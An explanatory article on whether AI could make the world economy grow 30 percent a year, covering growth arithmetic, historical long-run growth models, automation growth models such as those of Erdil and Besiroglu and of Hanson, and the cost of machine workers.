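# Could AI make the economy grow 30 percent a year? The models, the evidence and what abundance would do to wages

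## What growth of 30 percent a year means and who expects it

Economic growth is the annual increase in what an economy produces. Output per person in the United States has grown steadily, by roughly 2 percent a year, for 150 years, which the economist Charles Jones takes as a starting point in *AI and Our Economic Future*. Total world output grows by about 3 percent a year. Some economists and AI researchers think that machines able to do most human work would raise that rate to 30 percent or more, and might keep raising it. Others expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to annual growth in the coming decades.

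By late 2026 the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the total for the whole world. Growth rates here are "real", meaning adjusted for inflation, so a year in which every price doubles and nothing else changes counts as no growth. World output grows a little faster than output per person in the richest countries because it also includes population growth and faster growth in poorer countries that are catching up. That is why people in this debate cite both 2 percent and 3 percent as "the current rate".

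Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output an economy gets from a given amount of capital (machines, buildings, computers) and labour. If a bakery bakes 5 percent more bread than last year with the same ovens and bakers, its TFP has risen by 5 percent. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, calculated as the average wage times the number of workers, divided by output. It is about 60 percent in the United States, and the owners of capital and land get the rest. Economists have built most of modern growth theory around two regularities, steady growth per person and a steady labour share. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, ask under what conditions AI would break them.

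### The arithmetic

An economy growing 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years. At 30 percent a year, it doubles in 2.6 years and is almost 14 times its original size after ten years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 10 years (start = 1) | Size after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 15% | 5 | 4 | 8.1 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 | 51 |
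| 100% | 1 | 1,024 | 32,768 |

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) recommend first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the yearly growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes only 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today. Moll and Imas bet that most people who start this way would end up with much lower growth rates than people who guess a rate directly. Growth would not jump overnight either, and a slow start means faster growth is needed later. If the economy grows 2 percent a year for the first five years, doubling by year 15 takes about 6.1 percent a year over the remaining ten.

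This checks intuition and provides no evidence about AI. Someone who expects robot factories to build more robot factories may sincerely answer "fifty times as rich". But the check does catch a common confusion between the level of output and its growth rate. The Standard's *Elon Musk says AI will add US$30 trillion to global economy* reports that Musk expects AI to add 20 to 30 percent "to global economic growth", equal to $20 trillion to $30 trillion of production. The dollar figure only makes sense as a rise in the level of world output. If all of it came in one year, growth that year would be close to or at 30 percent. Spread over ten years, it would add between 2 and 3 percent a year, which is a big change but a different claim from growth of 30 percent a year.

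### A burst, a faster pace, or a pace that keeps rising

"AI will bring 30 percent growth" can be any of three claims, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

Growth of 30 percent a year may mean a burst that lasts some years while the economy climbs to a new level, after which growth falls back to roughly the old rate. Economists call this a level effect. Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an example in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his widely read 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that raising science spending from 1 percent to 20 percent of GDP would speed up growth for decades, but not permanently, because new ideas get harder to find. Even a temporary burst can be enormous, since an economy growing at 30 percent a year becomes ten times larger in under nine years. People living through those years could not tell from the yearly figures alone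 whether the pace would last.

Or it may mean a lasting rise in the growth rate. The usual precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which took world growth from near zero to more than 2 percent a year, and growth never fell back to its old rate.

The boldest version of the prediction is super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises year after year. Growth at a constant 30 percent is merely exponential. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two kinds of "growth explosion", and most later writers have kept their labels. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any given date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a definite date.

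Trammell and Korinek give an example that fits Type I. Suppose machines can do all the work, including building more machines, and keep improving. The number of robots doubles in year one, triples in year two, and so on. The growth rate rises every year but never becomes infinite.

For Type II, Aghion and colleagues use the equation

dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

where A is the level of technology, the left-hand side is how fast it rises, and φ (phi) is a number above zero. With φ at exactly zero this would be ordinary exponential growth. Anything above zero means that each advance speeds up the next by more than enough to keep the percentage rate constant, and A then passes every finite value before the date 1/(φA₀^φ), where A₀ is the starting level. Numbers make this less strange. Set φ to 1 and choose units so that growth starts at 3 percent a year. The first doubling takes 16.7 years, the next 8.3,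 the next 4.2, each half as long as the one before, and because those times add up to a finite sum, infinitely many doublings fit into 33.3 years. Growth reaches 30 percent a year in year 30. Infinity arrives a little over three years later.

Output can't literally become infinite in finite time, as it would in a Type II explosion, because production takes energy and materials and the Earth has finite amounts of both. Aghion and colleagues name the second law of thermodynamics as the sort of limit that would eventually bind. But the 2020 version of Trammell and Korinek's review, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, points out that basic physics also rules out exponential growth that continues forever, even at the familiar 2 percent a year. The impossibility of a literal Type II explosion is therefore a weaker objection than it looks. Trammell and Korinek take seriously a path that resembles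 a growth explosion for a while, until land, energy or something else limits it.

According to the later version of the review, humanity uses energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. If energy use rose in step with output, growth of 30 percent a year would use up that margin in about 32 years, and growth of 2 percent in about 430. This is a rough estimate, since output per unit of energy can improve and nobody is going to cover the whole planet in solar panels. But it suggests that growth of 30 percent a year could continue for decades before reaching the energy limit, leaving room for an economy thousands of times the size of today's.

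### Where the 30 percent comes from

The figure goes back to a definition of powerful AI by its effects. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on when "transformative AI" might arrive, and needed a definition that did not depend on how the systems worked. Cotra's definition was AI capable of speeding up economic growth tenfold. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence*, Cotra explains that this was chosen because the Industrial Revolution had done roughly the same, raising growth from about 0.1 percent a year to about 1 percent. Ten times today's 2 to 3 percent is 20 to 30 percent. Because the definition requires only the capability, AI could be transformative even if laws, habits or slow adoption kept actual growth well below that level.

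Cotra's colleague Davidson (2021) took the top of the range in that definition and asked, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, whether gross world product would grow by more than 30 percent in a year at some point before 2100. Davidson wanted to check Cotra's dates for transformative AI. If there were strong economic grounds to expect growth of about 3 percent a year for the rest of the century, that would rule out explosive growth, and transformative AI along with it. Davidson found no such grounds and concluded that explosive growth is plausible but far from certain. On the estimates Davidson uses, world growth has risen from 0.03 percent to 0.3 percent to 3 percent a year, so 30 percent would be the next tenfold step.

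Nothing special happens at 30 percent in any growth model, though. It is a round number that stands for another Industrial Revolution, starting from where we are now. A world that grew 25 percent a year for a decade would fall short of the threshold but still end up more than nine times as rich.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tightened the definition. They call growth explosive when real gross world product in some year exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. If a catastrophe cut world output from 100 to 60 and output recovered to 84 the next year, that 40 percent growth would not count, because the world would still be poorer than before the catastrophe. Output would have to pass 130. They also specify output as statistical agencies would measure it under conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies, with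 new kinds of product included, so benefits that never show up in the accounts do not count. A single year of such growth meets the definition, even if the growth does not last.

Aschenbrenner's essay treated the same number as a minimum. He writes that the economy could see growth of "30%/year and beyond, quite possibly multiple doublings a year". Multiple doublings would mean growth of at least 300 percent a year, ten times the lower figure. Aschenbrenner says this follows fairly straightforwardly from economists' models. Many standard models do give such rates once someone assumes that machines can replace workers almost everywhere, but the result depends mostly on that assumption. The essay lists things that could hold back the GDP figures, such as rules that require doctors and lawyers to be human and public resistance to robot factories. It also reprints a table of how long the world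 economy took to double in each era, from 230,000 years among hunters to 15 years under modern industry. The row for superintelligence has question marks instead of a doubling time.

### What people at AI companies have said

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, does not expect explosive growth as defined above, though he is often counted among those who do. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 he said that AI may bring growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, faster than the economy has ever grown, but not 300 percent. Moll and Imas cite a slightly lower range, 10 to 15 percent, from his interview with *The New York Times* that month. The economy would double in about seven years at 10 percent growth and in under four at 20 percent. Amodei also worried that growth might be uneven, running at 50 percent in Silicon Valley and the places socially connected to it, and at not much more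 than its present pace everywhere else.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher and colleague of Amodei's at Anthropic, seems to have gone further. Moll and Imas quote a widely shared post in which Douglas advises people to start "pricing in economic doublings" when they think about the 2030s. They interpret this as growth of 100 percent a year, but the words they quote give no period for a doubling. The economy would double almost four times in a decade at 30 percent a year, and twice at 15 percent, so the post is consistent with growth in Amodei's range or higher.

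Elon Musk, who endorsed that post, had already made a forecast of his own. In a post on December 24, 2025, which ForkLog reproduces, he wrote that double-digit growth was coming within 12 to 18 months, or between late December 2026 and June 2027. ForkLog takes this as a forecast for the United States. Musk added that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years if "applied intelligence" is a proxy for economic growth, which he said it should be. A comparison from Jones counts against that assumption. People now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

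Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to keep improving very fast but to spread through the economy more slowly than most people assume, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Moll and Imas similarly expect the economy to lag behind the technology. They call themselves extremely bullish on AI's abilities and find nothing in standard growth theory that rules out double-digit rates, but they think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, whereas Davidson's question runs to 2100. Their view that explosive growth is very unlikely by 2040 is therefore compatible with Davidson's view that it is plausible this century, but not with Musk's timetable.

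## What ten thousand years of economic history show

Growth of 2 or 3 percent a year seems natural for an economy mainly because it has lasted longer than anyone can remember. Davidson counts two tenfold rises in world growth. The first, from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, took more than 6,000 years, from about 5000 BCE to 1400. The second, from 0.3 to 3 percent, took about 500 years. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30 percent within decades, but whether to expect that depends on what caused the pattern.

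### People and ideas

The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more people produce more ideas, and those ideas make it possible to feed more people. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) built a small model of this loop and tested it on population estimates going back a million years.

The loop depends on ideas being what economists call nonrival, which means that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Only one farmer at a time can use a plough, but every farmer in the world can use its design, and inventing the design takes the same work however many of them use it. Kremer assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so a population twice as large has ideas twice as fast. Better technology then lets people grow more food on the same land. In a poor farming society the extra food doesn't make people richer for long,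 because the population grows until income per person is back at subsistence. The larger population has ideas faster still, so growth speeds up each time the loop repeats.

Output is Y = A·p^α, where A is technology, p is population and α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed. Income per person is then A·p^(α−1). For income to stay at subsistence, population has to grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, or three times as fast if α is two-thirds. Technology grows at the rate g·p, where g is each person's inventiveness, so population grows at the rate g·p/(1−α). This rate is proportional to the size of the population, whereas under exponential growth it would not depend on size.

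In Kremer's figures, the world's population generally grew faster as it got larger, until the late twentieth century. It rose from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in the year 1, an average of 0.037 percent a year. In the 1960s it grew 2 percent a year. Across 37 periods, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

Many other things also rose over the same millennia, so Kremer compared regions that had developed separately. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people means more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. Tasmania was about as thinly populated as Australia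 but lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer puts the odds that the four regions still inhabited would rank in order of size by luck at 1 in 24. The result is suggestive, but it covers only four places, and Davidson points out that Eurasia may simply have started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

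### A curve that reaches infinity in 2047

David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to world output, which he considers a better indicator than population of a society's capacity to innovate. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted an equation in which output Y grows each year at the rate

s·Y^B + δ + a random shock

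Here s is a constant, δ covers losses such as worn-out tools and forgotten skills, and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. Growth is exponential when B is zero and follows Kremer's proportional rule when B is one. If B is anywhere above zero, a growing economy tends to reach infinity in finite time, as in a Type II explosion. For 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of the world economy raises its growth rate by a little under half.

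*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's plainer account of the same work, uses small numbers to show why growth speeds up. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and makes one unit of output a year. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so each input grows by 4 units in the next generation, from 2 to 6. Tripling all four multiplies output by nine, to 36. If technology had stayed constant, output would only have grown in proportion to the other inputs.

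Roodman's estimate is close to a square root, which is easier to calculate with. Suppose growth starts at 3 percent a year and rises in proportion to the square root of output, so that an economy four times as large grows twice as fast. Output after t years is then 1/(1 − 0.015t)² times its starting level.

| Years from start | Output (start = 1) | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3% |
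| 20 | 2 | 4.3% |
| 40 | 6.3 | 7.5% |
| 50 | 16 | 12% |
| 60 | 100 | 30% |
| 66 | 10,000 | 300% |
| 66.7 | infinite | infinite |

For the first 20 years, this would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary long boom, because most of the acceleration comes in the last decade.

Roodman's own curve reaches infinity sooner. Starting from world output of $74 trillion in 2019 (in 1990 dollars), half of the simulated futures reach infinity by 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The median date for the first year of 30 percent growth is 2043. In the fitted model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, but nobody should take that number seriously because it assumes that the equation is right.

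The predicted date of the explosion barely depends on the ancient estimates, which are the least certain. When Roodman raised or lowered them in line with their uncertainty, the date only moved between 2043 and 2050. Recent data matter much more. Fitted to figures that end in 2000, the model puts the explosion in 2031, and adding the next 19 years moves it to 2047. Growth has been slower than the curve implies. If we ignore the random shocks, an explosion in 2047 with B at 0.55 implies that the world should already have been growing about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. If the same formula starts from 3 percent growth in 2019, the explosion moves to about 2080.

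Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard theory assumes, and that it could shrink as well as grow. In one of his simulations, the economy takes off, uses up its natural resources and then collapses.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to two thousand years of population figures. They predicted, apparently in jest, that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026, a date that passed last month. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

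### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Von Foerster's curve failed because people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Kremer's fuller model allows for this. Population growth has an upper limit, so once technology improves faster than population can grow, income per person rises above subsistence. Parents' time is then worth more and education matters more, so they have fewer children. Davidson dates the change in the leading economies to about 1880. After that, extra output raised incomes instead of population. Worldwide, births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s.

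Growth continued, helped by a rising number of researchers, but it stopped accelerating. Davidson thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that population growth has ultimately sustained steady growth since then. If so, income growth should slow this century as population growth slows, unless something else does the work that additional people would have done.

If machines could do everything that workers and researchers do, an economy could spend its output on more AI systems, which would produce new ideas and raise output further. This loop could run faster than it ever did with people, because even at its fastest the human population grew only about 2 percent a year, and a new worker takes most of two decades to raise.

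This makes the historical argument conditional on AI. Roodman's data include no AI, and without it his curve is a poor guide to this century, because population stopped rising with output long ago. The argument also holds only if growth stopped accelerating because birth rates fell. New ideas may instead have become much harder to find in the twentieth century, in which case adding machine researchers would help less. Davidson checked this in several growth models and found that growth would have kept accelerating, even with ideas getting harder to find, if population had gone on rising with output. That result comes from models, however, and can't be tested by experiment.

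### Steady growth and bad data

The most reliable figures are also the strongest evidence against expecting explosive growth. Charles Jones starts from 150 years of steady US growth. That period included the arrival of electrification, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet, but none of them permanently raised the growth rate above 2 percent. If AI is another technology of that kind, it may only keep growth at 2 percent.

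People who take explosive growth seriously answer that none of those inventions could replace people across the whole economy, so none of them restored the loop. This answer fits the theory, but it means we can't use the best-measured period of economic history to test the theory's main claim about AI.

Roodman thinks the steady growth of the last two centuries is harder to explain than the acceleration before it. Growth theory easily explains acceleration once output can increase every input, including technology. Textbook models produce constant growth because their builders assume that technology improves at a constant rate. A steadily growing population could also produce steady growth, but US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s while income per person stayed on trend. The last two centuries could therefore be a pause in a longer acceleration,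 or a transition to slower growth.

The evidence for the longer acceleration rests on figures that are mostly guesses. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas supplied most of the early population numbers for both Kremer and Roodman, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." One database gives a margin of error of 100 percent for 10,000 BCE, 75 percent for the year 1 and 25 percent for 1700. Output figures are less reliable still, because they also require estimates of income. Roodman sets income at a subsistence level of $400 a year in 10,000 BCE and fills most of the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, income in his series drops after the Black Death, when historians think that European survivors got richer. Filling gaps this way also accounts for some of the curve's smoothness.

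The record could also fit a single step up in growth in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, a view that Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* compares with smooth acceleration. Income per person certainly looks more like a step. Americans today have about 100 times the income needed to avoid starvation, so growth of 2 percent a year can't have lasted much more than 230 years, or their ancestors would have starved. Roodman's own tests also favour a break. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than 90 percent of the outcomes his model generated from earlier data, and growth in recent decades has been slower than the model predicts.

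In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, Roodman accepted that growth may well have come in episodes, and that all of them may be behind us. He also wrote that the data are so bad that elaborate statistics may add little to ordinary argument. But he doesn't think a history of episodic growth rules out another jump. The economist Robin Hanson modelled history as a series of separate growth eras, each much faster than the last, and concluded that the next one might double output in days or weeks. A commenter in the same discussion suggested that smooth growth in one sector could look like a jump in world output. An automated sector that doubles every year or two is hardly noticeable in world output while it is small. Once it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds 5 percentage points or more to growth, and after it doubles again, it adds twice that.

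### Whether one tenfold rise is a precedent for another

Even if growth did rise from 0.3 to 3 percent, it may not follow that it can rise from 3 to 30. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, his review of Davidson's report, the economist Benjamin Jones argues that the tenfold ratio means very little because the starting point is so uncertain. If early growth was 0.03 percent, the rise to 3 percent was a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300 percent growth plausible. If early growth was zero, the ratio is infinite. History shows that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points, but going from 3 to 30 percent would take a rise of 27 points, which has never been observed.

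Jones also doubts that people grasp what 30 percent annual growth means. Twenty-five years of it would make them roughly 1,000 times as rich. Airports would have to give way to something as far beyond airports as airports are beyond stables, and airline owners and pilots would fight the change.

Davidson grants that the ratio is sensitive and says he therefore relies on it less. But he imagines two economists arguing in 1600. One says that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, and might do so again. The other says that history only shows growth rising by 0.3 points, and that 3 percent growth is absurd because the economy would double in 25 years. The first economist was right. Davidson also proposes counting only growth rates that lasted through several doublings of world output, so that no one can get whatever ratio they like by picking an early rate close to zero.

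The story of 1600 shows that Jones's argument can fail, but not that the tenfold argument usually works, because Davidson set it just before the biggest acceleration on record. An economist who used the same reasoning in 1920 would have expected 30 percent growth within decades, and a century later it still hasn't happened. The two men ended up closer to agreement. Davidson agreed that 30 percent growth becomes less plausible the longer it is supposed to last. Jones, who calculated that a hundred years of it would make people 250 billion times as rich, conceded that a limited period, perhaps a decade, was easier to believe.

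## Growth when machines can replace workers

History can't settle whether machines would restart the old loop between output and population, because no economy has ever been able to build its own workers. Growth theory can at least work out what would follow if one could. Most of it starts from the textbook production function:

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is total factor productivity. The exponent a is capital's share of income, so it is about 0.4 if workers get 60 percent.

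If a bakery doubles both its ovens and its bakers, it bakes twice as much bread. If it doubles only its ovens, the equation gives an increase of 32 percent, because the same bakers have to run all of them. Doubling the ovens again adds another 32 percent but costs twice as much as the previous doubling. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. But twice as many ovens still need twice as many repairs. A country that saves a fixed share of its output therefore reaches a point where all its saving goes on replacing worn-out capital. After that it can grow only by adding workers or improving A.

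Saving more would raise growth only temporarily. If a country permanently doubled its saving rate, output would end up about 59 percent higher than otherwise, but growth would return to its old rate. Labour is the obstacle, because investing in machines doesn't produce more people.

### Capital that does the work of labour

Suppose now that machines can do everything people do. Labour becomes an accumulable input, meaning one that an economy can increase by investing output in it. Twice as many machines produce twice as much, so output is proportional to capital, and

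growth rate = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

where depreciation is the share of capital that wears out each year.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion in 2019, when GDP was $20 trillion, so capital was worth 3.5 years of output. With saving of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, growth is 0.25/3.5 − 0.05, or 2.1 percent a year. If machines can replace workers, the economy could keep growing at that rate without new technology or more people, but that is roughly as fast as it grows today. Even if people saved all their income, growth would be only 23.6 percent. To grow 30 percent a year while saving 25 percent, an economy needs capital worth about 0.7 years of its output, a fifth of the 2019 figure.

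Trammell and Korinek describe output per unit of capital in a fully automated economy as the number of machines one machine can build in a year. The case for explosive growth therefore depends on how cheaply hardware can replace a worker.

### The price of a machine worker

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how growth depends on c, the cost in dollars of building one AI worker. Their model uses the textbook production function, with an exponent of 0.7 on labour and no technological progress. The economy divides its investment between AI workers and other capital, such as buildings, and grows fastest when 70 percent goes to AI workers. Fitted to US figures for 2019, the model gives a growth rate of about 1,262·s·c^(−0.7) minus depreciation, where s is the saving rate. The table applies this formula with 5 percent depreciation, and the growth column assumes a saving rate of 25 percent.

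| Cost to build one machine worker | Capital, in years of output | Growth per year | Saving rate needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.3 | 76% | 11% |
| $15,000 | 0.7 | 33% | 23% |
| $50,000 | 1.5 | 11% | 54% |
| $150,000 | 3.3 | 2.5% | over 100%, so impossible |

Their own estimate is $15,000. They start from Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 basic arithmetic operations a second, and price that much computing on Nvidia's H100, the leading data-centre chip when they wrote. That is the cost of a year's computing, whereas the formula needs the cost of buying the hardware. On the same figures, one H100 costs $30,000 and does as much computing as 1.6 brains, so the hardware costs about $19,000 a worker. Using that cost lowers growth only to 27 percent.

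Depreciation matters more, because AI chips lose value much faster than buildings do. If capital as a whole lost 30 percent of its value each year, growth at $15,000 a worker would be under 8 percent. Getting growth back to 30 percent would take a saving rate of about 40 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that some East Asian countries have reached that rate.

The estimate of the brain's computing power could also be far off. Carlsmith's higher figure is ten times as large, which raises the price of a machine worker to $150,000, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth would then be unlikely at the hardware prices of the time. The $15,000 figure also leaves out a body. Erdil and Besiroglu put industrial robot systems for jobs such as spot welding at around $100,000 each. Adding one to every AI worker would cut growth to about 4 percent, although many jobs don't need a body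 and a robot can work more than one shift.

Newer estimates are based on the work that AI systems do rather than on comparisons with the brain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) looked at software tasks that take a person about an hour. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, could do such a task for $1 to $10, while a software engineer would cost $50 to $100. Epoch AI used the amount of text that OpenAI's models process each day to estimate that the company had enough hardware for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to 300 million. The brain-based method gives only about 100,000 workers for the same chips, so it may overstate the cost of machine work by a factor of 70.

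*Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, roughly estimates that an H100 can do an hour of expert labour in half an hour. A chip running all year would then do the work of nearly nine full-time people, at about $3,400 each, and the formula would give growth of 100 percent a year. But both estimates cover only tasks that models can already do. Other tasks may need much more computing, or a body, and any job that includes them still needs a worker.

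*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of AI performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. A September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, puts the fall at a factor of 13 a year since 2023. At rates like these, the $150,000 worker would cost less than $15,000 within about a year.

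But both figures hold performance constant, and users tend to move to stronger models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices it charges customers. At that rate, the total over 250 working days would be more than $150,000. For now, this comes on top of the researcher's salary. When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time.

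A machine worker would be worth building even at about fifty times the price needed for explosive growth. On the 2019 figures, an extra worker adds about $78,000 a year to US output, and capital earns about 8.6 percent a year before depreciation. A machine that fully replaced a worker and lasted as long as other capital would pay for itself at any price below about $900,000. Trammell and Korinek point out that this break-even price rises with wages, so if machines can do all work at some price, full automation eventually becomes profitable even if they never get cheaper. But near the break-even price, it would hardly change the growth rate at first.

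### Hanson's model

In 2001 Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, derived growth of 45 percent a year by a different route. He assumed that doubling all inputs would less than double output, so adding machines couldn't sustain growth by itself. Growth in his model is driven by the falling price of computers, which he assumed would halve every two years, a continuous rate of decline of about 35 percent a year.

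Hanson gave labour an exponent of 0.25, ordinary computers 0.02 and all other capital 0.5. He set population growth at 1.5 percent a year and general technological progress at 1 percent. Before machines can replace people, growth in percent is

(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3

Once they can, labour's exponent moves over to computers:

(1 + 0.27 × 35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45

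The top line becomes five times as large because cheaper computers now mean cheaper labour. The bottom line halves because investment can increase almost every input. World output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If jobs that only humans can do kept a weight of 0.05, it would double every 27 months, which is still growth of about 31 percent a year.

Hanson called his parameters conservative, and some of them are. But if computer prices stopped falling, the second formula would give annual growth of 4.3 percent, the same as before machine intelligence. If prices halved every five years, it would give about 21 percent. Hanson also left out depreciation and assumed that new machines are ready as soon as someone pays for them.

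He also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience, so growth speeds up progress. In that version, lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and lowering it to 0.24 makes growth accelerate without limit. The model can show that an acceleration is possible, but its growth rates aren't very useful as forecasts because a change of one percentage point alters them so much.

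Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also tie growth to computing. They expect full automation to raise output growth towards the rate at which computing capacity accumulates, which they put at 20 to 30 percent a year on the long-run trend in chips. They add that machines don't have to be perfect replacements for people. Capital can sustain growth on its own if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, a measure of how readily one can replace the other, is far enough above 1. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that this elasticity is no higher than 1 today, which is why adding machines alone doesn't keep an economy growing.

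### When growth rises and when it accelerates

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did all the research. With fixed technology, the automated economy grows at a constant rate. If machines also keep improving, the result is a Type I explosion.

However, growth may speed up only slowly. Suppose that output per unit of capital improves by 2 percent a year. In an automated economy that starts with capital worth 3.5 years of output, growth would take 80 years to rise from 2.1 percent a year to 30 percent. An economy that starts with capital worth only 0.7 years of output would grow 30 percent a year from the start and 66 percent a year 35 years later.

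Machines might not have to replace people everywhere. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, machines take over the making of machines, but consumer goods still need human labour under the textbook function. If capital grows 30 percent a year and its exponent in consumer goods is 0.4, consumption grows 12 percent a year. The example depends on that exact form of the function, because human labour would hold consumption back if people and machines were any harder to substitute for each other.

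Whether growth accelerates depends on how much output rises when every input that investment can increase is doubled. If output less than doubles, growth from investment fades, as in the bakery with too few bakers. If output exactly doubles, growth can continue at a steady rate. If it more than doubles, growth speeds up, as in Roodman's example of an economy that doubles its labour, capital, skills and technology. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues express the last case in money, saying that growth is explosive when each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

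Technology can tip the balance, and this is the first of three arguments that Erdil and Besiroglu make for explosive growth. An automated economy can double its machines and its research at the same time. Growth accelerates if

r + d > 1

Here d is the number of times output doubles when all accumulable physical inputs double, and r, the returns to research, is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. They take r to be 0.32 for the US economy, from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Without automation, d is only capital's exponent of about 0.4, so d + r is 0.72, which is consistent with growth that doesn't explode. With full automation, d is close to 1, the sum is 1.32, and doubling all the inputs multiplies output by 2.5. The condition for explosive growth would still hold if d fell to 0.69.

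This argument assumes that machines can do both research and production. We can use it to work out whether growth accelerates, but not how soon it reaches 30 percent a year.

Their second argument is the rapid expansion of the AI workforce, with its $15,000 workers. This expansion requires no new technology. The third argument applies even if growth eventually returns to normal. Suppose AI takes over 90 percent of tasks and can do practically unlimited amounts of each, while all the inputs once spread across the economy move into the remaining 10 percent. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. That is growth of more than 30 percent a year if the rise takes 17 years, but less than 10 percent a year if it takes 50.

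Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the weakest of the three. Nobody knows what fraction of tasks would be left unautomated, and "practically unlimited" assumes a great many chips. If machines only increased the input to each task tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. By their estimate, which is based on the human brain, all the computing hardware in the world when they wrote could have run at most 100 million AI workers.

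### Land and other fixed inputs

Investment can't produce more land, and some natural resources are limited too. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed input to the production function and assume that its share of income stays constant. Long-run growth then equals the growth rate of technology divided by that share. Natural resources now account for less than 5 percent of income. With a 5 percent share and technology improving 1 percent a year, a fully automated economy would eventually grow 20 percent a year. Without automation, labour is also in fixed supply, and the same calculation gives 1.5 percent.

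So a little land changes the kind of growth more than its speed, because the rate settles at a constant level instead of rising forever. That level depends heavily on the share of income that land and resources earn. If they earned 20 percent, growth would settle at 5 percent.

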